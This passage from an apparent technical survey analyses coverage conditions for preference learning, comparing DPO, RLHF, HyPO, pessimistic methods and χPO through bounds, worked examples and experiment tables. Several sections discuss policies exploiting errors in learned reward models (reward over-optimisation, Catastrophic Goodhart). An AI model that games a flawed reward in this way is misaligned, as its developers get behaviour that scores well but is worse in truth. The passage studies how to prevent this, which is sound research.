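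Because the loss does not fully determine the policy, the result of training depends on the model. Suppose that each response has its own score, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training starts from π_ref. Each gradient step raises the score of one response in a pair, lowers the other by the same amount, and leaves the score of y₃ unchanged. After training, the ratio of y₁ to y₂ is 3 to 1 and the probability of y₃ is about 0.87 × 10⁻⁶, slightly less than at the start. The trained policy is almost exactly π*, although the loss also allows much worse policies.

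Other set-ups lack this protection. In Song and colleagues' simulation with 500 unrelated responses, the average probability of the unseen responses rose. Plain gradient descent on separate softmax scores from a uniform start would have lowered it, so the direction depends on how the policy is parametrised and optimised. In a real language model, responses share parameters, so an update on one changes the probability of many others. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that probability in such models shifts towards responses outside the data when the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely. *MaPPO* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", found in studies of training dynamics, in which DPO moves probability from nearly all alternatives to the response that the model already favours most. This failure differs from the sudden promotion of a one-in-a-million response, but it can also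 produce bad answers.

### Restricting the policies or changing the loss

If the loss permits too many policies, one remedy is to restrict which policies are allowed. A limit on the KL divergence from π_ref, covered in the next section, does this directly. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) analyse a different restriction in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*. They study a family of offline losses that includes those of DPO and IPO, and assume that the logarithms of all the probabilities involved lie within R/4 of zero. They also assume that the policy class contains a policy π* that minimises the expected loss on every possible pair. For DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences, π* is the usual KL-penalised optimum.

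Their coverage condition concerns π* alone. For every policy in the class, the squared error of its log-probabilities (centred for each prompt) may be at most C times as large under π* as on the data. If the learned policy π comes within ε of the smallest expected loss, they show that

KL(π*‖π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2)·(Cε/c),

averaged over prompts, where c measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

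This is consistent with the claim that DPO needs global coverage, because the limit on log-probabilities also applies to π_ref when π_ref is the baseline in the loss, as it is in DPO. Every response must then have a probability of at least e^(−R/4) under π_ref, so C_glo is at most e^(R/4). The theorem therefore still requires global coverage, but through R, which enters the bound exponentially. In the example with π_ref(y₃) = 10⁻⁶, the optimal policy gives y₃ with probability 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, so R must be at least 59, which makes e^R about 5 × 10²⁵. The proof needs less than this, since the exponential factor only requires a limit on how far the log-probabilities of π and π* differ. Early stopping or an extra penalty may provide that limit.

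The measure is also now KL(π*‖π), which is large when π gives too little probability to responses the optimal policy π* favours, but increases only slightly when π puts some extra probability on bad responses. For the policy (0.679, 0.226, 0.095) it is only 0.1, even in the original example where KL(π‖π_ref) is infinite.

The shape of the loss affects both c and R. DPO's logistic loss flattens as the gap between the two responses grows, so c shrinks exponentially, and nothing stops the gap from growing. A squared loss keeps its curvature and penalises gaps that overshoot the target. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 770-million-parameter model and another language model as judge. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared loss stayed stable. They estimated R as the average gap at the end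 of training. With π_ref as the baseline, this was 73 for the logistic loss and 4.7 for the squared loss, and the estimates of c were 0.00066 and 2 respectively.

These results favour the squared loss, but Song and colleagues' negative result applies to IPO, which is exactly this squared loss with π_ref as its baseline. Better curvature limits how far the policy separates responses in the training data, but it cannot determine the total probability of responses outside that data.

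Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, change the part of the DPO loss that causes this problem. They show that the expected loss has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. The first rewards responses that tend to win their comparisons, and the second pulls the implied rewards of any two responses together, which pulls π towards π_ref. The second term uses no labels, so it could be computed over all possible responses, but ordinary DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs.

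With the full second term, every unlabelled response must have the same ratio π/π_ref at the optimum, if an optimum exists. Responses that win more often than they lose get a higher ratio, and those that lose more often get a lower one. In the modified three-response example, y₁ cannot have a ratio much above 2, because its probability cannot exceed 1. The ratio for y₃ must be lower than that of y₁, which keeps the probability of y₃ below about 2 × 10⁻⁶. So an offline loss can rule out the counterexample without new samples or labels. The full term takes too much computation for a language model, so Guo and colleagues approximate it by treating all unlabelled responses as a single response, with probability equal to one minus the total for the labelled ones. Other changes to the regulariser, such as the one in χPO, give guarantees that require only coverage of the target policy.

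### Are DPO and RLHF equivalent?

The counterexample is relevant to an older claim that DPO and two-stage RLHF are the same method in theory. Song and colleagues call this claim folklore and point out that it requires the implied reward to be correct for every prompt and response. Supervised learning offers only accuracy on average over the data, which is a much weaker condition.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) confirm that RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum under ideal conditions. They then relax the assumptions about the models while keeping unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the policy class is too small to contain the optimal policy, RLHF is at least as good as DPO and sometimes strictly better, because it still finds the best policy in the class. If the reward class is too small, DPO has the advantage because it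 does not use that class. These differences can arise even when there is no gap in coverage.

Their result for finite data doesn't either. If the reward depends on only k of d features, a reward learner that exploits this can reduce its error to about k·log(d)/n, whereas in their construction DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With 5 relevant features out of 1,000 and constants ignored, the second bound is nearly thirty times the first.

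Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a different condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They claim that the two methods are equivalent if and only if, for every pair in the data, the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. This condition can fail when π_ref strongly favours the worse response. For example, suppose that β = 1, π_ref gives the better of two responses 10% of the time, and the better response's reward is higher by log 3. The optimal policy then gives the better response only 25% of the time, so the condition fails.

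But DPO still finds the optimal policy in this example if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Raters then prefer the better response 75% of the time, and DPO minimises the expected loss by tripling that response's odds from 1:9 to 1:3, which gives it the optimal probability of 25%. Yang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because this half of their proof gives each pair a single fixed label. The loss then keeps falling as the winner's odds increase, so DPO overshoots the optimum. This would happen even if their condition held, since this step of the proof does not use it. The overshoot also does not distinguish DPO from RLHF with a learned reward, because a reward model with a free score for each response would widen the gap between the scores without limit on the same labels. The problem can arise in practice, as most preference datasets contain one label per pair, but it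 comes from the labels and the lack of regularisation.

When preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of data matters more. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives the minimiser of the DPO loss without assuming that model and finds that this minimiser shifts probability towards responses that appear more often as preferred than as rejected. DPO and RLHF may converge to very different policies in this setting, depending on the data.

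In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the difference between DPO and RLHF in terms closer to coverage. They interpret DPO as solving the KL-penalised problem only on the two labelled responses, using real human labels, while RLHF solves it on the policy's own responses, using scores from an imperfect reward model. They tested both methods on a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. As DPO moved further from π_ref, its accuracy on held-out comparisons kept improving, but its win rate against π_ref rose and then fell. The counterexample allows accuracy to improve while the generated responses get worse, but the experiment does not show that uncovered responses caused the decline. The RLHF run had no such decline over the range tested, though DPO had the higher win rate at small KL divergences, before its decline began.

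## Local coverage and reinforcement learning with an online KL penalty

Unlike DPO, two-stage RLHF samples from the policy during training, so a response that has become common adds to the measured KL divergence even if it is missing from the labelled data. Song and colleagues show that RLHF therefore has a guarantee under a weaker condition than global coverage.

This condition, local KL-ball coverage, limits the density ratio only for policies near π_ref. For a radius K, let

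C_loc(K) = max of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all x and y and all policies with KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K,

where the KL divergence is an average over prompts, as in the objective. C_loc never exceeds C_glo, because the ball contains only some of the policies. The difference is greatest when π_ref gives a response zero probability. In the counterexample for DPO, where π_ref = (½, ½, 0), C_glo is infinite. But every policy with a finite KL divergence must also avoid y₃, so C_loc is at most 2.

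*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) contains an earlier version of the condition, which limits the KL divergence at every partial response instead of on average over prompts.

### From bounded rewards to a guarantee

Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′. A neural network has no such limit by nature, but developers commonly clip or normalise the scores during training. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective for the learned reward r̂. It must do at least as well on that objective as π_ref, which pays no penalty:

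E_π̂[r̂] − β·KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r̂].

Rearranging gives

KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≤ (E_π̂[r̂] − E_ref[r̂])/β ≤ 2R′/β.

Song and colleagues derive the same limit from the exact formula for π̂. The comparison with π_ref gives the limit for any policy that scores at least as well as π_ref, so this step does not need perfect optimisation.

The rest of the proof follows the one for DPO. Suppose that the average squared error of r̂ under π_ref is at most ε_rm, and that the true rewards also lie between −R′ and R′, so that the target policy π* is in the same ball. Changing the measure for one response from π* and one from π̂ then gives

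J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C_loc(2R′/β)·√(2ε_rm),

where J includes the KL penalty. If ε_rm shrinks as 1/n, reaching suboptimality ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to C_loc²/ε², which Zhao and colleagues later improved to C_loc/(βε).

The theorem needs only one fixed set of labelled comparisons. The fresh, unlabelled responses help to optimise the objective, but they cannot reduce ε_rm.

The analysis in *REBEL* (2024) isolates this benefit. The method repeatedly fits changes in the policy's log-probabilities to differences in reward between two responses, at least one of which comes from the current policy. The training data therefore always cover the current policy, and the guarantee depends only on how well they cover the policy used for comparison. But the theorem treats the reward as given, so it does not account for errors in a reward model fitted to old comparisons.

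Much of Song and colleagues' argument depends on the limit on the reward model's scores. They acknowledge that RLHF could fail in the same way as DPO if r̂(y₃) could grow without limit. DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if its policies had to take the form π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z with r from the same bounded class. With perfect optimisation, it would then fit the same reward as RLHF and return the same policy. Song and colleagues respond that developers can easily clip a reward model's scores, whereas the reward implied by a DPO policy has no comparable natural limit.

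### How much weaker the condition is

The following calculation, which is not in Song and colleagues' paper, tests how many large ratios a KL ball excludes. Take a single prompt and a response y₀ that π_ref gives with probability p. Let a new policy give y₀ with probability q and otherwise answer as π_ref does. The KL divergence is convex, so for this mixture it is at most q times its value for a policy that always gives y₀:

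KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ q·ln(1/p).

A ball of radius K therefore contains the mixture with q = K/ln(1/p), provided that K is no larger than ln(1/p). Its ratio for y₀ is about

q/p = K/(p·ln(1/p)).

For p = 10⁻⁶ and K = 1, q is 7.2% and the ratio is about 72,000. If y₀ is the rarest response, C_glo is 10⁶, so the local coefficient is at most 14 times smaller. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the exact KL divergence of such a mixture. With that formula, a ball of radius 1 allows q = 9.5% and a ratio of about 95,000.

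For language models, the density ratios can be far larger. Kwa and colleagues searched for 133-token sequences that a reward model would score highly, and the best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2 chat. A policy that outputs this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matches Llama 2 chat has a KL divergence of only 13.4, but its largest density ratio is about 10^580.

Averaging the KL divergence over prompts makes the condition even stronger. A policy can copy π_ref on every prompt except one and always answer that one with y₀. If that prompt makes up a share s of all prompts, the KL divergence is s·ln(1/p). With K = 1 and p = 10⁻⁶, the policy is inside the ball whenever s is below 7.2%, and its probability ratio to π_ref at y₀ is 10⁶. In a varied set of prompts, where each is rare, C_loc can therefore equal C_glo.

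The version in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* rules this out by applying the KL limit to each prompt separately. However, its theorem concerns reward without the KL penalty, and getting closer to the best reward takes a weaker penalty and more training steps. The radius in its sample-complexity bound grows as 1/ε³. With ε = 0.1 and every other quantity in the formula set to 1, the radius is 108,000. Even with a C_glo of 10^470, no policy's KL divergence could exceed about 1,082, so a ball of radius 108,000 would exclude no policies.

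A KL limit constrains the policy more tightly on responses that it gives often. Within a ball of radius 1, a policy that gives a response half the time can make that response at most 14 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Much larger ratios are possible only for responses that remain fairly uncommon. Song and colleagues note that the ratio can be as large as exp(K/π(y|x)), which grows very quickly as π(y|x) falls.

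Using the average ratio in place of the maximum does not solve the problem. In the mixture with q = 7.2%, the average ratio is about 5,200, although the KL divergence, which averages only the logarithm of the ratio, is below 1. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent a policy from exploiting errors in the reward, and they add a χ² penalty.

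But the ratio can exaggerate the harm. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, moving 9.5% of the probability to the worst response lowers the average reward by at most 0.19. If rewards are unbounded, the loss has no such limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores of responses from π_ref are heavy-tailed, meaning that very high scores are more common than under any exponential distribution, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy gives responses with scores above t about c/t of the time, which raises the average score by roughly c. As t grows, the KL divergence falls towards zero. If errors in the reward model cause the high scores, the true reward need not improve.

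The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to have this problem. Scores for 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. The sequence with a log-probability of −1,340 would also have been a poor target for training, since a model that produced it 1% of the time would have raised its average score by only about 0.02.

### Limits that come from the reward

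The KL ball contains many policies that RLHF could never return. With exact optimisation, the policy is π_ref·exp(r̂/β)/Z, so the argument that limited C* to e^(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1 applies to it too. Scores between −R′ and R′ span a range of 2R′ instead of 1, so for every response,

π̂(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ e^(2R′/β).

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that such a limit holds for every policy that could be optimal, a property they say earlier studies had largely overlooked.

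Because each log-ratio is at most 2R′/β, their average, the KL divergence, also satisfies Song and colleagues' limit. Their proof uses only the limit on the average and takes the largest ratio of any policy that satisfies it, so the resulting bound can be much looser. With R′ = β = 1, no ratio for an RLHF policy can exceed 7.4, but the corresponding KL ball, of radius 2, includes policies with ratios of at least 145,000 if the rarest response has probability 10⁻⁶.

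The limit on rewards rules out the failing DPO policy from the previous section, but the KL ball does not. When π_ref(y₃) = 10⁻⁶, the policy (0.679, 0.226, 0.095) has a KL divergence of about 1.1, so it lies inside the ball of radius 2. But its implied reward for y₃ is more than 11 higher than for either of the other responses, while rewards between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2.

When β is small, the limit on rewards offers much less protection. At β = 0.1 and R′ = 1, e^(2R′/β) is about 4.9 × 10⁸. If a reward model mistakenly gives y₃ a score of 1 and both other responses a score of −1, the RLHF policy chooses y₃ 99.8% of the time, although π_ref chooses it once in a million. The KL ball now has radius 20 and contains every policy, since no policy can have a KL divergence from π_ref above 13.8. For a π_ref whose rarest response has probability 10^−470, 4.9 × 10⁸ would still be far smaller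 than C_glo, but too large to explain why a few tens of thousands of comparisons are enough in practice.

These limits also affect Song and colleagues' conjecture that covering the target policy alone is not enough for ordinary RLHF, because a policy with a small KL divergence can still have very large density ratios. Wu and colleagues prove that this coverage is enough for the KL-penalised objective, even if the learner uses its reward estimate without correcting for uncertainty. For a fixed β and bounded rewards, their result contradicts the conjecture. The number of comparisons might still have to grow exponentially as β falls, and their bound for online learning contains the factor e^(1/β).

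Kim and colleagues define a local coefficient that avoids the problem of mixtures. They consider policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, apart from the normalising constant, and measure the distance between policies by the distance between their parameters. Their ball is centred on the target policy instead of π_ref. If two policies' parameters differ by at most r and the feature vectors have length at most 1, no density ratio between the policies exceeds e^(2r). Their coefficient compares how much the features vary under the two policies, so it may be far smaller than e^(2r).

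All the results based on distance from π_ref assume that π_ref also generated the comparisons. If another model did, a policy can stay close to π_ref and still give responses on which the reward model is unreliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares KL penalties of different strengths with a method that directly models which responses the reward model can score reliably. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose consistently only near the initial policy. The other method avoided over-optimisation at larger KL divergences, which suggests that the region where the reward model was reliable was not a KL ball.

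### Reversing the KL divergence

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian et al., 2025) also studies the forward divergence KL(π_ref‖π), which is an average over responses from π_ref, so a learner can estimate it without sampling from the new policy. The paper defines a second local coefficient as the largest density ratio among policies with KL(π_ref‖π) ≤ K.

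This ball excludes even fewer large ratios than the usual KL ball. A mixture that gives y₀ with probability q keeps at least a fraction 1 − q of every other response's probability, so its forward KL divergence is at most −ln(1 − q), however rare y₀ is. With K = 1, q can be as high as 63%. For p = 10⁻⁶, this gives a ratio of about 632,000, compared with 95,000 for the usual KL divergence.

Replacing the penalty in the objective changes the best policy to

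π(y|x) = β·π_ref(y|x)/(Z̃(x) − r(x,y)),

where Z̃(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that y₀ has a reward of 1, every other response has a reward of 0, and p = 10⁻⁶. At β = 0.1, this policy gives y₀ 90% of the time, whereas the policy with the usual penalty gives it 2.2% of the time. A forward penalty mainly charges for taking probability away from common responses. Here that charge is only 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23, which is well below the gain in reward of 0.9.

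Aminian and colleagues prove bounds on the loss in the penalised objective that fall as 1/n with the usual reverse KL penalty and as 1/√n with a forward KL penalty. When the loss is measured in reward alone, both bounds fall as 1/√n, but the forward KL bound requires setting the penalty weight β to 1/n. The penalty then weakens as n grows, so the ball of policies around the reference policy has to expand, and the coverage coefficient in the bound can also increase.

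They mainly study training with several reference models, which can improve coverage. With the forward penalty, the combined reference is a weighted average of the models' probabilities, so it covers any response that at least one model can produce. With the usual penalty, it is a normalised geometric mean, which gives a response zero probability if any of the models does. If two equally weighted models assign probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² to a response, its density ratio can be at most 200 under the average, but the limit can be as high as 10,000 under the geometric mean. To benefit from the better coverage, the learner must also draw the labelled responses from the combined reference.

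### HyPO: DPO with an online KL penalty

In 2024, Song and colleagues used their theory to design hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh responses to the usual DPO loss. They started with the problem of minimising the DPO loss subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β. Since R′ is unknown, they replaced the constraint with a penalty whose strength, λ, they tuned.

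At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs and samples two new responses to each prompt from the current policy. It penalises each new response by its log-ratio, with the other response's log-ratio as the baseline, so the update discourages whichever response has the higher log-ratio. This requires no reward model, value network or new labels.

Song and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee for the constrained version as for RLHF, with C_loc in place of C_glo. But HyPO's implied rewards have no upper limit, so the ratio limit e^(2R′/β) does not apply, and the constraint alone would still allow the policy (0.679, 0.226, 0.095).

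The penalised version does better in this example. If no comparison includes y₃, many policies fit the data equally well, and even a very small penalty favours the one with the lowest KL divergence. That policy keeps the correct 3 to 1 ratio between y₁ and y₂ and gives y₃ a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. Fresh samples make this possible because y₃ would appear in about one in ten of them if its probability grew to 9.5%, whereas it almost never appears in the original data.

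Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared 600 of the summaries with human-written ones, and the win rate in the table is the share of these comparisons that the model won. The table also includes results from *REBEL*, whose set-up Song and colleagues mostly followed, for comparison with PPO. Iterative DPO applies the DPO loss to new pairs that a reward model has labelled.

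| Method and source | Win rate, 1.4B | KL, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B | KL, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Song and colleagues | 42.2% | 44.9 | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| HyPO, Song and colleagues | 46.4% | 27.1 | 50.5% | 49.0 |
| DPO, *REBEL* | 42.7% | 29.6 | 53.7% | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO, *REBEL* | 47.2% | 29.7 | 63.1% | 28.1 |
| PPO, *REBEL* | 51.7% | 29.3 | 67.4% | 27.2 |

HyPO clearly reduced the KL divergence. It also limited drift from π_ref more than DPO did when Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes through the data instead of one. The evidence that HyPO improved quality is weaker. At 1.4 billion parameters, the gain of 4.3 percentage points is less than twice the standard deviation across three runs. At 2.8 billion, the DPO baseline in *REBEL* had a higher win rate than HyPO, so differences between the two implementations mattered more than the online penalty.

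Controlling the KL divergence also does not explain PPO's advantage at the smaller size, where *REBEL* reports almost the same KL divergence for DPO and PPO but a win rate nine points higher for PPO. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO did not match online RLHF and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons, updating only the last four layers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answers to general instructions, the length-corrected win rate was 26.0% for the original model, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Average scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning differed by less than half a point.

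These chat results do not isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because HyPO also had a penalty on response length and DPO did not. Sampling slowed training. One pass through the data took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 hours with DPO on the same eight GPUs.

Changing the source of the comparisons had a much larger effect. In *REBEL*, DPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.9% when trained on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses, labeled by a reward model, compared with about 28% when trained on the original UltraFeedback comparisons.

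## Covering only the target policy: pessimistic methods

A limit on the KL divergence excludes some policies with extreme density ratios but leaves many others. Pessimistic methods penalize such policies instead of forbidding them. They lower the estimated reward of each response in proportion to the uncertainty of the estimate, so the learner gains nothing by favoring responses that are rare in the data. The number of comparisons needed then depends on how well the data cover the target policy alone.

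### The half of the error that pessimism removes

In Xiong and colleagues' decomposition, the loss of the policy π̂ with the highest estimated reward, compared with a target policy π*, is at most

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*].

The first term comes from underrating the target policy's responses, and the second from overrating the learned policy's. In this section, J is the true reward without the KL penalty unless stated otherwise. The inequality also holds with the penalty because the penalty terms cancel.

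Both terms are averages over responses that did not generate the data. To bound them, let e be the error r̂ − r* minus its average under π_ref for each prompt, as in the sharper bound for DPO, and let γ² be the average of e² under π_ref. Write C(π) = E_π[π/π_ref] for the average density ratio, which equals 1 + χ². Since e averages zero under π_ref, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for any policy π,

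|E_π[e]| = |E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)·e]| ≤ γ·√(C(π) − 1).

For the target policy, the factor is √(C* − 1), where C* = C(π*) is an average ratio, not a maximum. For the learned policy π̂, the bound has to allow for the worst policy in the class, because π̂ shifts towards rare responses that are scored too high, which raises C(π̂). Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) state in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that DPO's loss on the KL-penalised objective is at most of order √(C_max/n), apart from factors for the reward range and the size of the class. Here C_max is the largest average ratio of any policy in the class.

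Now suppose the learner optimises a pessimistic estimate r̲ that, with high probability, is no higher than r* for every response. The second term becomes E_π̂[r̲ − r*], which cannot be positive whatever policy π̂ the learner returns. Only E_π*[r* − r̲] is left to bound, and it depends on how well the data cover the target policy.

In the first section's example, two unlucky labels led the reward model to score B at 2, although B's true reward was 0 and A's was 1. Such labels occur 7% of the time if B's reward is 0, so a learner cannot rule out a reward of 0 at the 95% confidence level. A pessimistic learner therefore scores B at 0, stays with A and earns almost 1.

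This caution can also make the learner miss a good response. If B's true reward were 2, the same two labels would occur 53% of the time, and the pessimistic learner would still pass B over when they did. It is only guaranteed to compete with policies that the data cover. The data always cover π_ref, whose average ratio is 1, so as Huang and colleagues note, the learned policy is never much worse than the model it started from.

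### When a greedy learner can do without pessimism

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare a greedy and a pessimistic learner that use the same fitted reward. The data are numerical ratings instead of preferences, and there is no KL penalty. The greedy learner gives the response with the highest estimated reward. The pessimistic one chooses, among policies that give a single response to each prompt, the policy that maximises

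E_π[r̂] − γ·√(C(π) − 1).

The deduction equals the error bound above, so it offsets the second term for every policy. The loss is then at most 2γ·√(C* − 1). Half of this bound comes from underrating the target policy and half from the deduction applied to it.

A greedy learner does not always need coverage of every response, however. It only ever gives responses that its fitted reward ranks first, so a rare response does no harm if no candidate reward function would rank it first. For each prompt x, let A_F(x) be the set of responses that at least one candidate ranks first, alone or in a tie. Lee and colleagues define the restricted coefficient

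C_F = E_x[ max over y in A_F(x) of 1/π_ref(y|x) ]

and bound the greedy learner's loss by 2γ·√(C_F − 1).

Suppose π_ref gives A half the time, B 49.9% of the time and C 0.1% of the time. If every candidate ranks A or B first, C_F is about 2, even though C is rare. If a single candidate ranks C first, C_F rises to 1,000, and the greedy bound rises from about 2γ to 63γ. The pessimistic bound stays at 2γ if A is the best response. The restriction is useful when every candidate ranks the rare responses low, as might happen if they are gibberish. A large neural network can probably represent a reward that ranks almost any response first, in which case the restricted coefficient is no better than the ordinary one.

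The pessimistic learner also needs more information, namely the probabilities under π_ref, which it uses to compute C(π), and a value for γ. Lee and colleagues point out that γ can include error from a reward class that does not contain the true reward, and the learner would have to bound that error in advance.

### From worst-case rewards to a supervised loss

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gave an early pessimistic method for learning from preferences. The method assumes that the reward is linear in known features, so the uncertainty about a response has an explicit formula like the φᵀΣ⁻¹φ of feature-based coverage. The guarantee depends on coverage of the target policy and on the number of features. Huang and colleagues object that such results do not carry over directly to language models, which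 have no fixed list of features.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2023) allows more general reward functions. Its algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward over this set. This accounts for uncertainty without an explicit formula for it, but searching over policies and reward functions together requires too much computation for a language model.

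Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, turned the idea into something cheap. They replaced the set with a trade-off in which an imaginary opponent chooses a reward that is bad for the policy but pays for fitting the data poorly:

max over π, min over r, of α·(E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)) + L(r).

Here L(r) is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons, and α sets the strength of the pessimism. Now swap the order, so that the reward comes first and the policy responds to it. The best response to r is the familiar π_r = π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z. Substituting r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z makes the Z terms cancel, and the whole bracket reduces to β·KL(π_ref‖π_r). The problem is then to minimise

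DPO loss + αβ·KL(π_ref‖π).

Apart from a constant, the extra term is the ordinary supervised loss on responses from π_ref. Developers can therefore add pessimism to DPO by also training the model to imitate some of the data.

But the swap is only valid under conditions such as convexity of the reward class, which means that the class contains every weighted average of its members. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the class is not convex and the method fails. It has one prompt and four responses:

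| Response | Probability under π_ref | Reward, candidate 1 (true) | Reward, candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₀ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| y₁ | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| y₂ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| y₃ | the rest | 0 | 0 |

With n comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that neither y₁ nor y₂ appears in the data. Both candidates then fit equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. If it does, with n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, DPO would give y₂ 69% of the time and earn an average reward of 0.16. The reference policy earns 0.25, and always answering y₀ would earn 0.5. The policy that always answers y₀ has a density ratio of only 2, so a method with a single-policy guarantee should earn close to 0.5.

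The supervised loss does not help here, however large α is. The two candidate policies are mirror images, and π_ref gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, so both policies have the same supervised loss. If the class also contained the average of the two reward functions, which scores y₁ and y₂ at 1/2 each, the supervised loss would favour it, and the policy would answer y₀ 99.98% of the time.

A class with two members is an extreme case, and a large network could probably represent the average as well. The example therefore rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that the method fails in practice. The example also depends on an unlucky tie-break. If the learner had picked the right candidate, DPO's reward would have been 0.84. The two outcomes average 0.5, the same as the reward for y₀, so DPO takes a fair gamble that a pessimistic method avoids.

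### χPO and its changed link function

Huang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty cannot replace pessimism, because it grows much more slowly than the uncertainty. The policy in the previous section gave a one-in-a-million response 7.2% of the time. For that policy, the error bound is 72γ, but the KL penalty at β = 0.1 is less than 0.1.

They use a χ² penalty instead. If the learner pays β·C(π), the second term of the error is at most

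γ·√C(π̂) − β·C(π̂) ≤ γ²/(4β),

which follows from completing the square and holds for every π̂. The coverage of the learned policy has dropped out. On the target's side, the penalty adds a cost of βC*, so the total loss is at most

γ·√C* + β·C* + γ²/(4β).

A large β makes the policy too conservative, and a small β lets it exploit errors in the reward. The best choice, β = γ/(2√C*), gives a loss of 2γ·√C*. Since γ² shrinks roughly as 1/n, reaching suboptimality ε in true reward takes a number of comparisons proportional to C*/ε².

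A developer could apply this penalty in two-stage RLHF, but Huang and colleagues also found a way to build it into DPO. Their method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), replaces each log(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref),

and clips the resulting difference between the two responses. The derivation follows that of DPO, with a penalty that combines χ² and KL. The χ² part supplies the pessimism. The KL part is there because the best policy under a pure χ² penalty can give some responses exactly zero probability, and the formula for the reward then no longer holds. Any positive weight on the KL part up to 1 leads to the same guarantee.

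For large ratios the logarithm hardly matters, so the ratio grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy's ratio is at most 1 + 1/β under the combined penalty and e^(1/β) under the KL penalty. At β = 0.05 these limits are 21 and about 490 million. In the four-response example, even if χPO picks the wrong candidate, it gives y₂ only 0.05% of the time and y₀ 99.9% of the time. If it picks the right candidate, it gives y₁ just as rarely, so its reward is 0.50, compared with 0.84 for DPO.

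A larger β would protect DPO too, but Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which a strong penalty lowers the reward. They show that DPO's loss can then be at least of order 1/log n for every choice of β, while χPO's loss is of order 1/√n. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would halve 1/log n and divide 1/√n by 100.

The guarantee for χPO assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, data from π_ref, and a policy class that contains the best policy under the combined penalty. The best β depends on C*, which the developer does not know. Choosing β without knowing C* still gives a guarantee against every target policy, but the number of comparisons needed grows with (C*)². Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best β from the data.

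Huang and colleagues also assume that the rewards implied by the policies have a limited range, V. One objection is that every policy in the class then has density ratios of at most about V/β, so global coverage holds by assumption. They reply that the best policy satisfies this limit anyway, so excluding policies that violate it loses nothing. A bound based on global coverage would also be looser, since β has to shrink as n grows. The same restriction would not be enough for DPO, because its target policy can have ratios as large as e^(1/β).

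Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee. When preferences can be cyclic, a natural goal is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover such a policy with a maximum ratio of 2, but every algorithm is suboptimal by at least a fixed amount on one of them, however large the dataset. Covering this policy is not enough because identifying it can require comparisons with opponents that the data do not cover.

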